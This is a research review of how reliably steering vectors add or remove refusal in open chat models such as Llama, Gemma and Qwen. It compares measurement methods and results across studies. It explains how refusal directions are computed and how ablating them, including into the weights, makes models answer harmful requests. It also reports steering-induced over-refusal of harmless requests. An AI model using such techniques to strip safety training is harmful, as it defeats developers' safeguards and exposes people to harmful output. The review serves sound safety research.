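# How reliably steering vectors control refusals and harmful outputs in language models

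## What a steering vector is and how refusal is measured

Chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen decline some requests because their developers give them safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A steering vector changes the same behaviour without any training. It is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal state while the model runs, to push its behaviour in one direction, for example towards refusing more. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change, so the model behaves as it did before once the researcher stops adding the vector.

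Steering vectors would give developers an easy way to adjust how often a model refuses. People who study the robustness of safety training are more interested in using them to suppress refusal. If a single vector can switch refusal off in a model that anyone can download, that is a reason to doubt how much protection the fine-tuning gives. Both interests depend on how reliably the vectors work, and their measured reliability depends on what an experiment did to the model and how it scored the replies.

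### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and as the channel through which layers communicate. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in the largest. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

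Information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it. Steering is possible because later layers read whatever a researcher adds to the stream just as they read the output of earlier layers. A complete description of a steering experiment therefore includes the layer and token positions at which the vector was added.

### Computing the vector

The usual recipe for refusal is a difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who tested thirteen open chat models, ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream at a given layer, at a position after the end of the request, where the model is about to start its answer. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

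r = (mean over harmful requests) − (mean over harmless requests)

Features that vary randomly between requests, such as topic or length, tend to average out, leaving the systematic differences between the two sets. The resulting vector has a direction and a length, and the length is the distance between the two means.

Researchers call this the refusal direction, though it may not represent refusal itself. The two sets of requests differ in how harmful they are, and they also differ in refusal because the model refuses the harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger", or may have no clear meaning. It can still be used to control refusal, which is all that the experiments need.

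Subramani, Suresh and Peters extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, but they had to run an optimisation for each new vector. In August 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues removed that step in *Activation Addition*. They ran GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed other text. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Later that year Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA), replaced the single pair with hundreds to average out noise. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and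 once with the other letter. They averaged the differences in activations at the answer letter and applied the resulting vector to safety-trained chat models, with refusal as one of seven behaviours. The published version of August 2024 appears under the name Rimsky and colleagues.

Two vectors labelled "refusal" can therefore come from different comparisons. CAA contrasts two answers to the same question, while the refusal direction contrasts two kinds of request. The resulting vectors may not point the same way, and a weak result for one is not evidence against the other.

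### Adding and ablating

Given a vector r, a researcher can do two basic things to an activation x. One is to add the vector times a multiplier λ:

x′ = x + λr

A positive multiplier pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it. The other is directional ablation, which removes from x whatever lies along the direction of r and leaves the rest alone. With r̂ for r scaled to length one:

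x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

A toy example with two numbers in place of thousands shows how adding the vector differs from ablating its direction. Suppose that harmful requests average (3,1) and harmless ones average (1,1). The difference in means is (2,0), so the two groups' averages differ only on the first axis. Adding this vector to a harmless request at (1,2) moves it to (3,2), which matches the harmful mean on the first axis, so the model should now refuse. Ablating the direction from a harmful request at (3,2) moves it to (0,2). Harmless requests average 1 on the first axis, so ablation has overshot and put the activation where neither kind of request normally falls.

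| Intervention | Harmless request at (1,2) | Harmful request at (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector, multiplier 1 | (3,2) | (5,2) |
| Add the vector, multiplier −1 | (−1,2) | (1,2) |
| Directional ablation | (0,2) | (0,2) |
| Affine edit, harmless level | (1,2) | (1,2) |
| Affine edit, harmful level | (3,2) | (3,2) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the end point depends on where the request started. Ablation sets the component along r to zero for every request, but zero is an arbitrary choice. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) made this point and proposed the correction in the last two rows. Its affine edit removes the component along r, adds the harmless mean's component along r, and then adds as much of r as the experimenter wants. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant, which here is the harmless reference point.)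 In the toy case, the edit sets the first number to 1 + 2α for every request, where α is 0 for the harmless level and 1 for the harmful level. Later work such as *COSMIC* (2025) calls plain addition and ablation "linear concept editing" to distinguish them from affine editing.

How much this matters depends on how far a model's ordinary activations lie from zero. On one of the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, plain ablation produced a string of symbols and the affine version produced readable text. Dang and Ngo (2026) explain more of the pattern in *Centered Ablation*. They show that ablation after the final layer adds a fixed bias to the token scores, scaled by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. That angle is measured from zero, but final-layer activations cluster around a shared direction far from zero.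 Ablating a refusal direction that overlaps with this shared direction therefore disturbs ordinary text too, and less of the refusal direction's length is left for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. After plain ablation at this layer, 86% of Llama-3.2-3B's replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B's output became repetitive on half of its prompts. Projecting the shared part out of the direction cut the repetition to 1%. The affine offset also recentres the edit, but on the three models with the most overlap, the share of harmless answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with this projection. The derivation holds only for the final layer, and most steering experiments intervene nearer the middle.

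A multiplier is meaningful only together with the length of the vector it scales, so multipliers from different papers can't be compared on their own. Turner and colleagues typically used values between 3 and 15, while Panickssery and colleagues, who rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, got their main results with 1 and −1. Comparing addition with ablation also requires caution, because the two are usually applied to different extents. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer but ablated it throughout the network, so a stronger effect from ablation would not show that removing a direction is easier than adding one.

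### Scoring the replies

Measuring a steering vector's effect takes the least compute when the model doesn't have to generate text. In the multiple-choice studies, the model is given a question with two answers, and the score is the probability it assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other. They plot this difference against the multiplier, fit a straight line and call its slope the steerability. If the difference is −1 at a multiplier of −1, 0.5 at a multiplier of 0 and 2 at a multiplier of 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

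A related shortcut for free text relies on models' tendency to begin refusals with the same few tokens. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply and take the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). A refusal probability of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the same quantity to choose among candidate vectors. The measure is quick to compute, but it covers only the first token. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, Gemma-2-9B under the corrected ablation no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 of its 240 replies later deflected the request.

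The oldest method for classifying whole replies is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", anywhere in the text. *INSEP* (2026) describes a version with 23 phrases that checks only the first 150 characters. The method is transparent, and the replies it flags are nearly always refusals, but it misses many others. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase matcher with an independent judge on 160 replies from models being steered towards refusal. Of the replies the matcher flagged, 97.9% were refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of the refusals the judge found. The refusals it missed contained no stock phrase and declined in other ways, for instance by objecting that a request perpetuates a stereotype.

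Broken text is the more serious problem. A large multiplier can make the model answer a harmful request by repeating "Here Here Here" until it runs out of space. The matcher counts this reply as a non-refusal because it contains no refusal phrase. In an experiment on removing refusal, that looks like success, and a multiplier that broke every reply this way would produce a refusal rate of zero. The same reply looks like a failure of the vector in an experiment on adding refusal. Khan and colleagues saw this problem in their results, where the matcher and the judge agreed 78% of the time overall, but only 60% at a multiplier of 10 and 50% at 20.

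Because of such errors, most studies add a judge of harm, usually a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the judge rates as answered harmfully. It can differ from the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, as Arditi and colleagues show by running the classifier Llama Guard 2 alongside their phrase list. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a model with its refusal direction removed explained that the Earth is round, so its response contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful material. Another model opened with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful material, which the phrase list counts as a refusal and the classifier as unsafe.

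Judge models can also be unreliable on broken text. Dang and Ngo gave the same 120 collapsed replies to two widely used classifiers. The HarmBench classifier called 1.7% of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 called 98.3% harmful. The two agreed on fluent replies. With Llama Guard as the only judge, plain ablation of Gemma-2-9B seemed to succeed on 64.8% of harmful requests and the corrected version on 18.4%. When they counted collapsed replies as failures, the figures were 15.8% and 17.3%, which eliminated the 46-point gap. Grading instructions can specify how to score collapsed replies, but they differ between papers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instructs its judge to score collapsed or repetitive output as a refusal, the opposite of how phrase matching scores it.

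A coherence check is therefore nearly essential. Dang and Ngo flag a reply that is long enough to test if a standard compression program can shrink it to under a fifth of its size, since repetitive text compresses well. Khan and colleagues flag replies of fewer than five tokens, long runs of one token, and text to which the unsteered model assigns very low probability; at one layer, this caught about 24% of the replies. Dang and Ngo count flagged replies as failures, whereas Khan and colleagues drop them, which changes the compliance rate. If 24 of 100 replies are flagged and the model complies in 38 of the other 76, the rate is 38% under Dang and Ngo's rule and 50% under Khan and colleagues' rule. *INSEP* avoids some of this by asking a judge three separate yes-or-no questions (whether the reply refused, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request) and using a different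 classifier to assess harm.

Scores on general knowledge tests are a poor substitute for reading a model's answers, because a model can still pick the right option out of four when its prose is considerably damaged. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no edit moved accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by more than 0.7 points, yet one edit substantially changed 88% of a model's answers to harmless prompts.

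The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Partial refusals are awkward to score. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses GPT-4o to sort replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. On 250 hand-labelled replies, GPT-4o made two errors, both of which confused partial with full refusal. Judges seem to do well when replies are fluent and the categories are clear, but strongly steered models often give replies that are neither fluent nor easy to categorize.

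### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call steering reliable or unreliable may be referring to any of four properties. The most common is a large average effect, meaning that steering moves the refusal rate or the answer probability far in the intended direction across a set of prompts. Most headline numbers measure this effect.

A vector's average effect can hide differences between prompts. If a vector raises the logit difference by 4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average gain is 1.5, even though the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on the second half. Prompts where this happens are called anti-steerable, and Tan and colleagues found multiple-choice datasets in which they made up almost half of the total.

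Another question is whether a vector changes only the target behaviour. A vector that makes a model refuse every request is consistent but nearly useless. Changes in behaviours other than the target are called entanglement. With refusal vectors, the most common form is over-refusal, but a vector can also affect accuracy, tone or truthfulness.

Finally, a vector's effect may not carry over to new conditions, such as another language or a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Tan and colleagues measure this by dividing the vector's steerability in the new setting by the steerability of a vector computed in that setting. A ratio of 1 means the two vectors steer equally well there.

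A vector can have some of these properties without the others, and which ones matter depends on who is steering. A developer who adds refusal to a deployed product needs all four, because users will send every kind of prompt and will notice if harmless ones stop working. Someone trying to get a harmful answer out of a downloaded model may only need the vector to work on one particular request, and they can try again if it fails.

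## Multiple-choice experiments

Most of the evidence on how a steering vector's effect varies across prompts comes from multiple-choice experiments. The model reads a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B), and the experimenter measures how strongly the model prefers one letter over the other, with and without the vector. This measurement detects shifts too small to change the answer, which a count of written refusals would miss.

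### Refusal in Llama 2 Chat

In their CAA experiments on refusal, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. One is about how to plagiarise an essay without detection, and its two options are advice and a refusal to help. They computed the vector from 408 questions and tested it on 50 others, using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat (7B and 13B). The first two rows below give the average probability of the refusing answer. The last row gives GPT-4's average rating of written answers, from 0 for a fully responsive answer to 10 for a refusal.

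| Measure | Multiplier −1 | No steering | Multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Multiple choice, 13B | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Written answers, 7B | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector shifted the 7B model from a clear preference for refusing to a slight preference for answering. Adding it had a smaller effect, partly because the probability of refusing started at 0.74 and had little room to rise. Both effects were smaller in the 13B model.

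A system prompt instruction raised refusal more than the vector did. Telling the 13B model to refuse every request raised the probability of refusal from 0.78 to 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it slightly, to 0.92. The vector was more effective than the instruction at lowering refusal. An instruction never to refuse reduced the probability only to 0.74, while the negative multiplier reduced it to 0.56 alone and to 0.41 when combined with the instruction.

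To get written answers, the researchers gave the model each question without the two options. The ratings hardly changed. The difference between 4.60 and 4.62 equals one point on one of the 50 answers. The same procedure did change written answers for other behaviors, moving the rating from 2.30 to 4.70 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and from 0.20 to 4.38 for preferring immediate rewards.

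Arditi and colleagues, whose team included Panickssery, describe the CAA refusal vector as effective on multiple-choice answers but not on long-form text. Panickssery and colleagues gave a more favourable summary in their earlier paper, writing that steering moved GPT-4's ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviours. Their numbers for refusal in the 7B model fit the later description better, but cover only multipliers of 1 and −1. They also print one example at 2 and −2 in which the text changes. Asked for its favourite planet, the model disclaimed personal preferences when they added the vector and chose Earth when they subtracted it. That is one harmless question, and the "refusal" is a disclaimer followed by a fact about Earth. Panickssery and colleagues didn't go much higher because larger multipliers damaged the text.

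The multiple-choice figures are averages over 50 questions, which can hide variation between prompts. Even on average, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer in both models, although the vector should make them more eager to agree with the user.

### Forty datasets, prompt by prompt

Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this variation. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, most of them from Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection in which each dataset has 1,000 machine-written questions about one trait. The traits include religious and political views, personality, interest in music, desire for power and willingness to be shut down. They computed each vector on 40% of a dataset's questions, used 10% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining half. They ran the experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, steering each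 prompt at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They defined a prompt's steerability as the slope of the logit difference against the multiplier.

On every dataset, the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. Where the vector worked well on average, as it did for willingness to accept a new but equally harmless goal, most prompts clustered around a high slope. Where it worked poorly, the prompts often split into two clusters. The dataset on preferring immediate rewards had one cluster on each side of zero, so the vector strengthened the trait on one group of questions and weakened it on the other. On several datasets, nearly half of the prompts were anti-steerable. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets, in case they had steered at the wrong one, and found the same layer for almost all of them.

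The answer format is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that on many datasets, the vector worked much better when the target answer was at one letter than at the other. A vector can therefore have a reasonably high average slope even if most questions with the target answer at the other letter are anti-steerable. Language models also often favour one letter regardless of the question, but that bias can't produce a negative slope. If a model always favours (B) by one logit, the preference is the same at every multiplier and doesn't affect the slope.

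The researchers balanced the data by randomising which letter carried the target answer before they computed the vectors, but this bias remained. The favoured letter also changes from dataset to dataset, so no single correction would work. Datasets with yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias, usually towards "Yes". Together the two biases accounted for a large part of the variation on some datasets and very little on others, where most of it remains unexplained.

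Largely the same traits were easy to steer in both models. The rank correlation between their steerability scores across datasets was 0.77 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones), although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. A smaller Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar orderings. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, switching models is unlikely to help when a trait steers badly, and success with one trait is little evidence that another will steer well.

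### Changed prompts

The same study tested whether a vector still works when the text around the question changes. In the simpler tests, the researchers computed the vector with an ordinary prompt and added a sentence before the user's question to encourage or discourage the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In the harder tests, they computed the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied it when the user's message discouraged the trait, or the reverse. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that none would seem more effective just because it was longer.

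Traits that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors lost strength on average, Qwen's more than Llama's, and for some traits they transferred poorly. The rank correlations don't measure lost strength, since they would be 1 even if every vector lost half of it.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The relation was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the share of steerability that survived. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for developers, as Tan and colleagues point out. People want to steer a model when it isn't behaving as they would like, which is when a vector computed under other conditions is likely to work worst.

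### Better training prompts

One possible fix is to compute the vector from prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried this on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in February 2026, describes the same experiments at greater length. The researchers made seven types of prompt, using every combination of one or more of three elements: an answer letter already filled in, as in CAA; an instruction to show or avoid the trait; and five worked examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, which were always in the same plain format.

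All seven prompt types moved the average preference in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six most steerable datasets, the average logit difference rose by 2.1 to 3.2, and 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some prompt types.

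These percentages count any fall in the logit difference, however small. If the difference drops from 5 to 4.9, the question counts as anti-steerable, though the model still gives the target answer with near certainty. The range of 29% to 43% therefore overstates how often steering changes an answer for the worse. It is still a poor result for a method meant to push in a known direction, because chance would give 50%.

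Too little data is not the cause, because more questions of the same kind would give almost the same vector. Braun compared vectors computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough to bring the cosine similarity above 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The seven prompt types produced different vectors for the same trait, with cosine similarities between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. These vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but their results were much less consistent on individual questions, and for some pairs of prompt types those results were negatively correlated. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on how the researcher built the vector, so a developer couldn't identify the difficult questions once and exclude them permanently.

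### Two predictors of success

The datasets differ a lot, but Braun and colleagues found two signs that help predict, before steering, which ones will work. Both are in the activations used to compute the vector.

The first is directional agreement. It is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences of the individual contrastive pairs. Take two invented datasets with two pairs each:

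| | Differences | Steering vector | Cosine with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset P | (3,1) and (3,−1) | (3,0) | 0.95 for both |
| Dataset Q | (1,3) and (1,−3) | (1,0) | 0.32 for both |

All four differences have the same length, √10 or about 3.16. The differences in P point in nearly the same direction, so their average keeps most of that length. The differences in Q mostly cancel, so the vector for Q is only a third as long as they are, and its direction is not close to that of either pair's difference.

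When the differences all have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector equals the vector's length divided by that length. Braun reports in the thesis that lengths vary little within a dataset, so the ratio also gives a rough estimate of agreement in real data. The differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which implies average cosines of roughly 0.5 and under 0.25. A cosine of 0.5 is substantial agreement in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but it still means that a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

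The other sign is how well the vector's direction separates activations for answers that show the trait from activations for answers that don't. Draw a line through the averages of the two classes, project every activation onto it, and rescale so that the averages fall at 1 and −1. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

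Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two classes, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. Adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 moves each activation two units to the right, and if the classes are bell-shaped, about 98% of the activations that started in the negative class land past the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. Only 69% then land past the midpoint, and 31% were already there before steering, so an activation's position on the line is weak evidence of which answer it came from.

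Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Both measures require little computation, since they use activations the researcher has already collected. Braun and colleagues interpret these associations as evidence that steering works when the model represents a trait along one consistent direction and fails when it doesn't.

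The prompt-type results complicate this reading, because adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more closely but didn't make the vectors steer better. With some of these prompt types, as few as ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set. A likely reason for the closer agreement is that the same instruction precedes every positive prompt, so the differences share whatever the instruction contributes, even if they share nothing related to the trait. Agreement seems to be a fair guide to steering when comparing datasets in one prompt format, but it is misleading when comparing formats.

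Braun also trained two standard classifiers to check whether another direction would separate the classes better. Even on poorly steerable datasets, these separated the answers with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that the model represents those traits cleanly along a different direction, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and with so few points in 4,096 dimensions, some separating direction almost always exists. Braun also acknowledges in the thesis that the results are correlations from one model, and that a coherent representation of the trait could cause both good geometry and good steering.

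### From answer letters to refusals

Tan and colleagues don't list refusal among their traits, and Braun and colleagues used the same collection. The CAA experiments do include refusal, as does *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which applies CAA to multiple-choice refusal questions at three model sizes. The share of anti-steerable prompts for refusal could fall anywhere in the 3% to 50% range found for other traits, or outside it. If steerability depends mostly on the dataset, averaging over those traits doesn't narrow the estimate for refusal.

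The more serious problem is that choosing the letter of a refusal differs from writing one. Tan and colleagues defend the multiple-choice format because earlier work found that multiple-choice and written behaviour generally correlate, and because a model that has begun its reply with a letter usually continues in line with that choice. The correlation holds reasonably well for most of the CAA traits but not for refusal. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison in which Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions.

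| 7B model, no steering | Probability of refusing answer | Rating of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 4.62 |
| Fine-tuned to choose refusal | 1.00 | 5.34 |
| Fine-tuned to choose the other answer | 0.00 | 4.34 |

Training could push the letter preference to either extreme while moving the written answers by less than one point out of ten. In the model trained to choose refusal, adding the refusal vector left the multiple-choice probability at 0.99 but cut the written rating from 5.34 to 4.42, the opposite of the intended effect. Since training on the same questions used to compute the CAA vector also barely changed what the model wrote, the vector's small effect on written refusals may be due more to those questions than to steering as a method.

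The geometry of the activations would not have revealed a problem. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations for the refusal questions, the refusing and non-refusing answers formed visibly separate clusters from the tenth layer on. Such separation is associated with success at shifting the model toward the intended answer letter, but these studies did not test whether it is associated with any other outcome.

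A multiple-choice prompt already contains both the refusal and the harmful answer. A model that picks the harmful answer produces only a letter, not harmful content, so the experiment can't measure an attack success rate. Like a general knowledge test, it also can't detect damage to the model's prose.

The multiple-choice format can also change how often models refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring models to answer with a letter makes them much less likely to refuse questions that they often decline in open-ended form. A refusal probability of 0.74 on the CAA questions is therefore not an estimate of how often Llama 2 Chat would decline them in conversation.

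## Free-text experiments on adding and removing refusal

The CAA refusal vector barely changed what Llama 2 Chat wrote. Vectors computed from harmful and harmless requests have a much larger effect on written answers. Arditi and colleagues used them to add and remove refusal in all thirteen chat models they tested. Later researchers have mostly accepted that result but disagree about whether refusal in these models is a single direction or several. The answer depends partly on whether the claim is that a single direction can control refusal or that refusal consists of a single direction.

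### One direction in thirteen models

The thirteen models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer and every token position after the request. They used another 32 requests of each kind to pick the vector that best removed refusal when ablated and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They tested that vector on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

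Without steering, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Ablating the direction removed most refusals and led to replies that a safety classifier rated as unsafe. The rate of unsafe replies varied with the model family, model size and system prompt. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

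To look for side effects, Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights, which has the same effect as ablating during every run. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. The researchers note that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

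Part of that fall seems to come from the choice of vector. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated the difference in means in seven models and measured falls of 3.0 to 8.3 points. They also trained a direction to remove refusal while leaving harmless answers unchanged. It removed refusal about as well, with smaller falls of 1.8 to 4.4 points.

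Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof". They chose the vectors by rules of thumb that are probably not optimal, and they warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Their experiments show that each of these models has a direction with the two effects, but not that it is the only one or that the model relies on it when it refuses normally.

Some evidence on that last point comes from adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, activations on 128 harmful requests aligned closely with the refusal direction, even after the researchers added a random string. When they added an adversarial suffix instead, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests. The model's own failures to refuse therefore involve the same direction, at least for the one suffix and one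 model they examined.

### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

Arditi and colleagues treated harmful requests as a single class. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by their reason and computed a direction for each of 11 categories. Six categories cover harm and policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model should not simply fulfil for other reasons, such as being incomplete or presupposing that the model has a body. The last category comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The researchers used 32 requests on each side of every comparison and tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

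On Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. New samples from the same category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95, so the differences are not sampling noise. The directions fell into two clusters, one for harm and policy and the other for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

The typical value is less informative than it looks, because most of the directions subtract the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the two category averages meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. We would therefore expect a similarity of 0.5 even if the two categories resembled each other no more than they resembled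 harmless requests. The similarity of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes does indicate that they have something in common.

To test what the directions do, Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The unsteered model had refused 50 of each and answered the rest, so its refusal rate, over-refusal rate and accuracy (the share of all 200 requests handled correctly) all start at 50%. The table gives the refusal rate and then the over-refusal rate, in per cent, after they added four of the directions.

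| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| General harm | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Requests presupposing a body | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Steering with almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% because refusal was correct only for the harmful half of the requests. The direction for incomplete requests was the main exception, and it had little net effect on Qwen.

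These results come from strong steering. At a tenth of the multiplier, Gemma's accuracy was 82.5% to 87%, and it refused 89% to 97% of the harmful requests and only 20% to 29% of the harmless ones. A vector that adds refusal should not reduce over-refusal from 50%. More likely, the 50% baseline doesn't reproduce when the researchers rerun the model. In their tests of different multipliers on Llama, a multiplier of 0 gave 44% refusal and 26% over-refusal. Without a fresh baseline for Gemma, we can't tell how much of the apparent improvement is due to the vector.

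The comparison between directions doesn't depend on that baseline, and it supports the paper's main claim that they all produce the same trade-off. Some directions need a larger multiplier than others to reach the same point. On Gemma, the direction for help with crimes gave 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at a multiplier of 30. The direction for requests that assume the model has a body gave 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal at a multiplier of 60.

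The directions do change the reasons the models give for refusing. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the refusals from 25 harmful requests per direction. With the body-related direction, every refusal from Gemma cited the model's own limitations, such as being a text-based AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. The harm-related directions mostly produced ethical or legal objections. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where the body-related direction most often produced safety objections.

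To explain why such different directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Any two lists shared between 73% and 98% of their features. The paper also reports that about 880 to 890 features appeared on all 11 lists, which can't be right, because some pairs shared fewer than 800. The overlap between pairs is still large, though the common pool of harmless requests probably contributes to it here too.

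### Discrepancies in the ablation results

The directions differed much more in their effects when ablated than when added. In the paper's main table, ablating the direction from a single category stopped between 0% and 73.5% of previous refusals, depending on the category and model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 69.5% to 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core, which the mixture captures.

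The appendix doesn't support those figures for the mixture. It reports five random draws of the mixed set for each model:

| Refusals stopped by the mixed direction (%) | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Appendix, average of five draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Appendix, best draw | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |

The numbers in the main table match other rows of the appendix. On Llama and Gemma, they come from the best of five draws under a stricter rule for selecting requests. On Qwen, the 87.1% comes from a direction computed from one dataset, so it isn't evidence that mixing categories helps. The direction for general harm came from the same dataset and stopped only 12.5% of refusals on Qwen. The best result for a single category is also different, with 73.5% in the main table and 91.8% in the appendix. If the appendix is correct, the most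 effective direction on Qwen came from a single category.

Adding and ablating still have very different effects in the corrected figures. On Gemma, adding the direction for professional advice made the model refuse every request, but ablating it stopped none of the refusals. Ablating most of the other single-category directions was almost as ineffective there.

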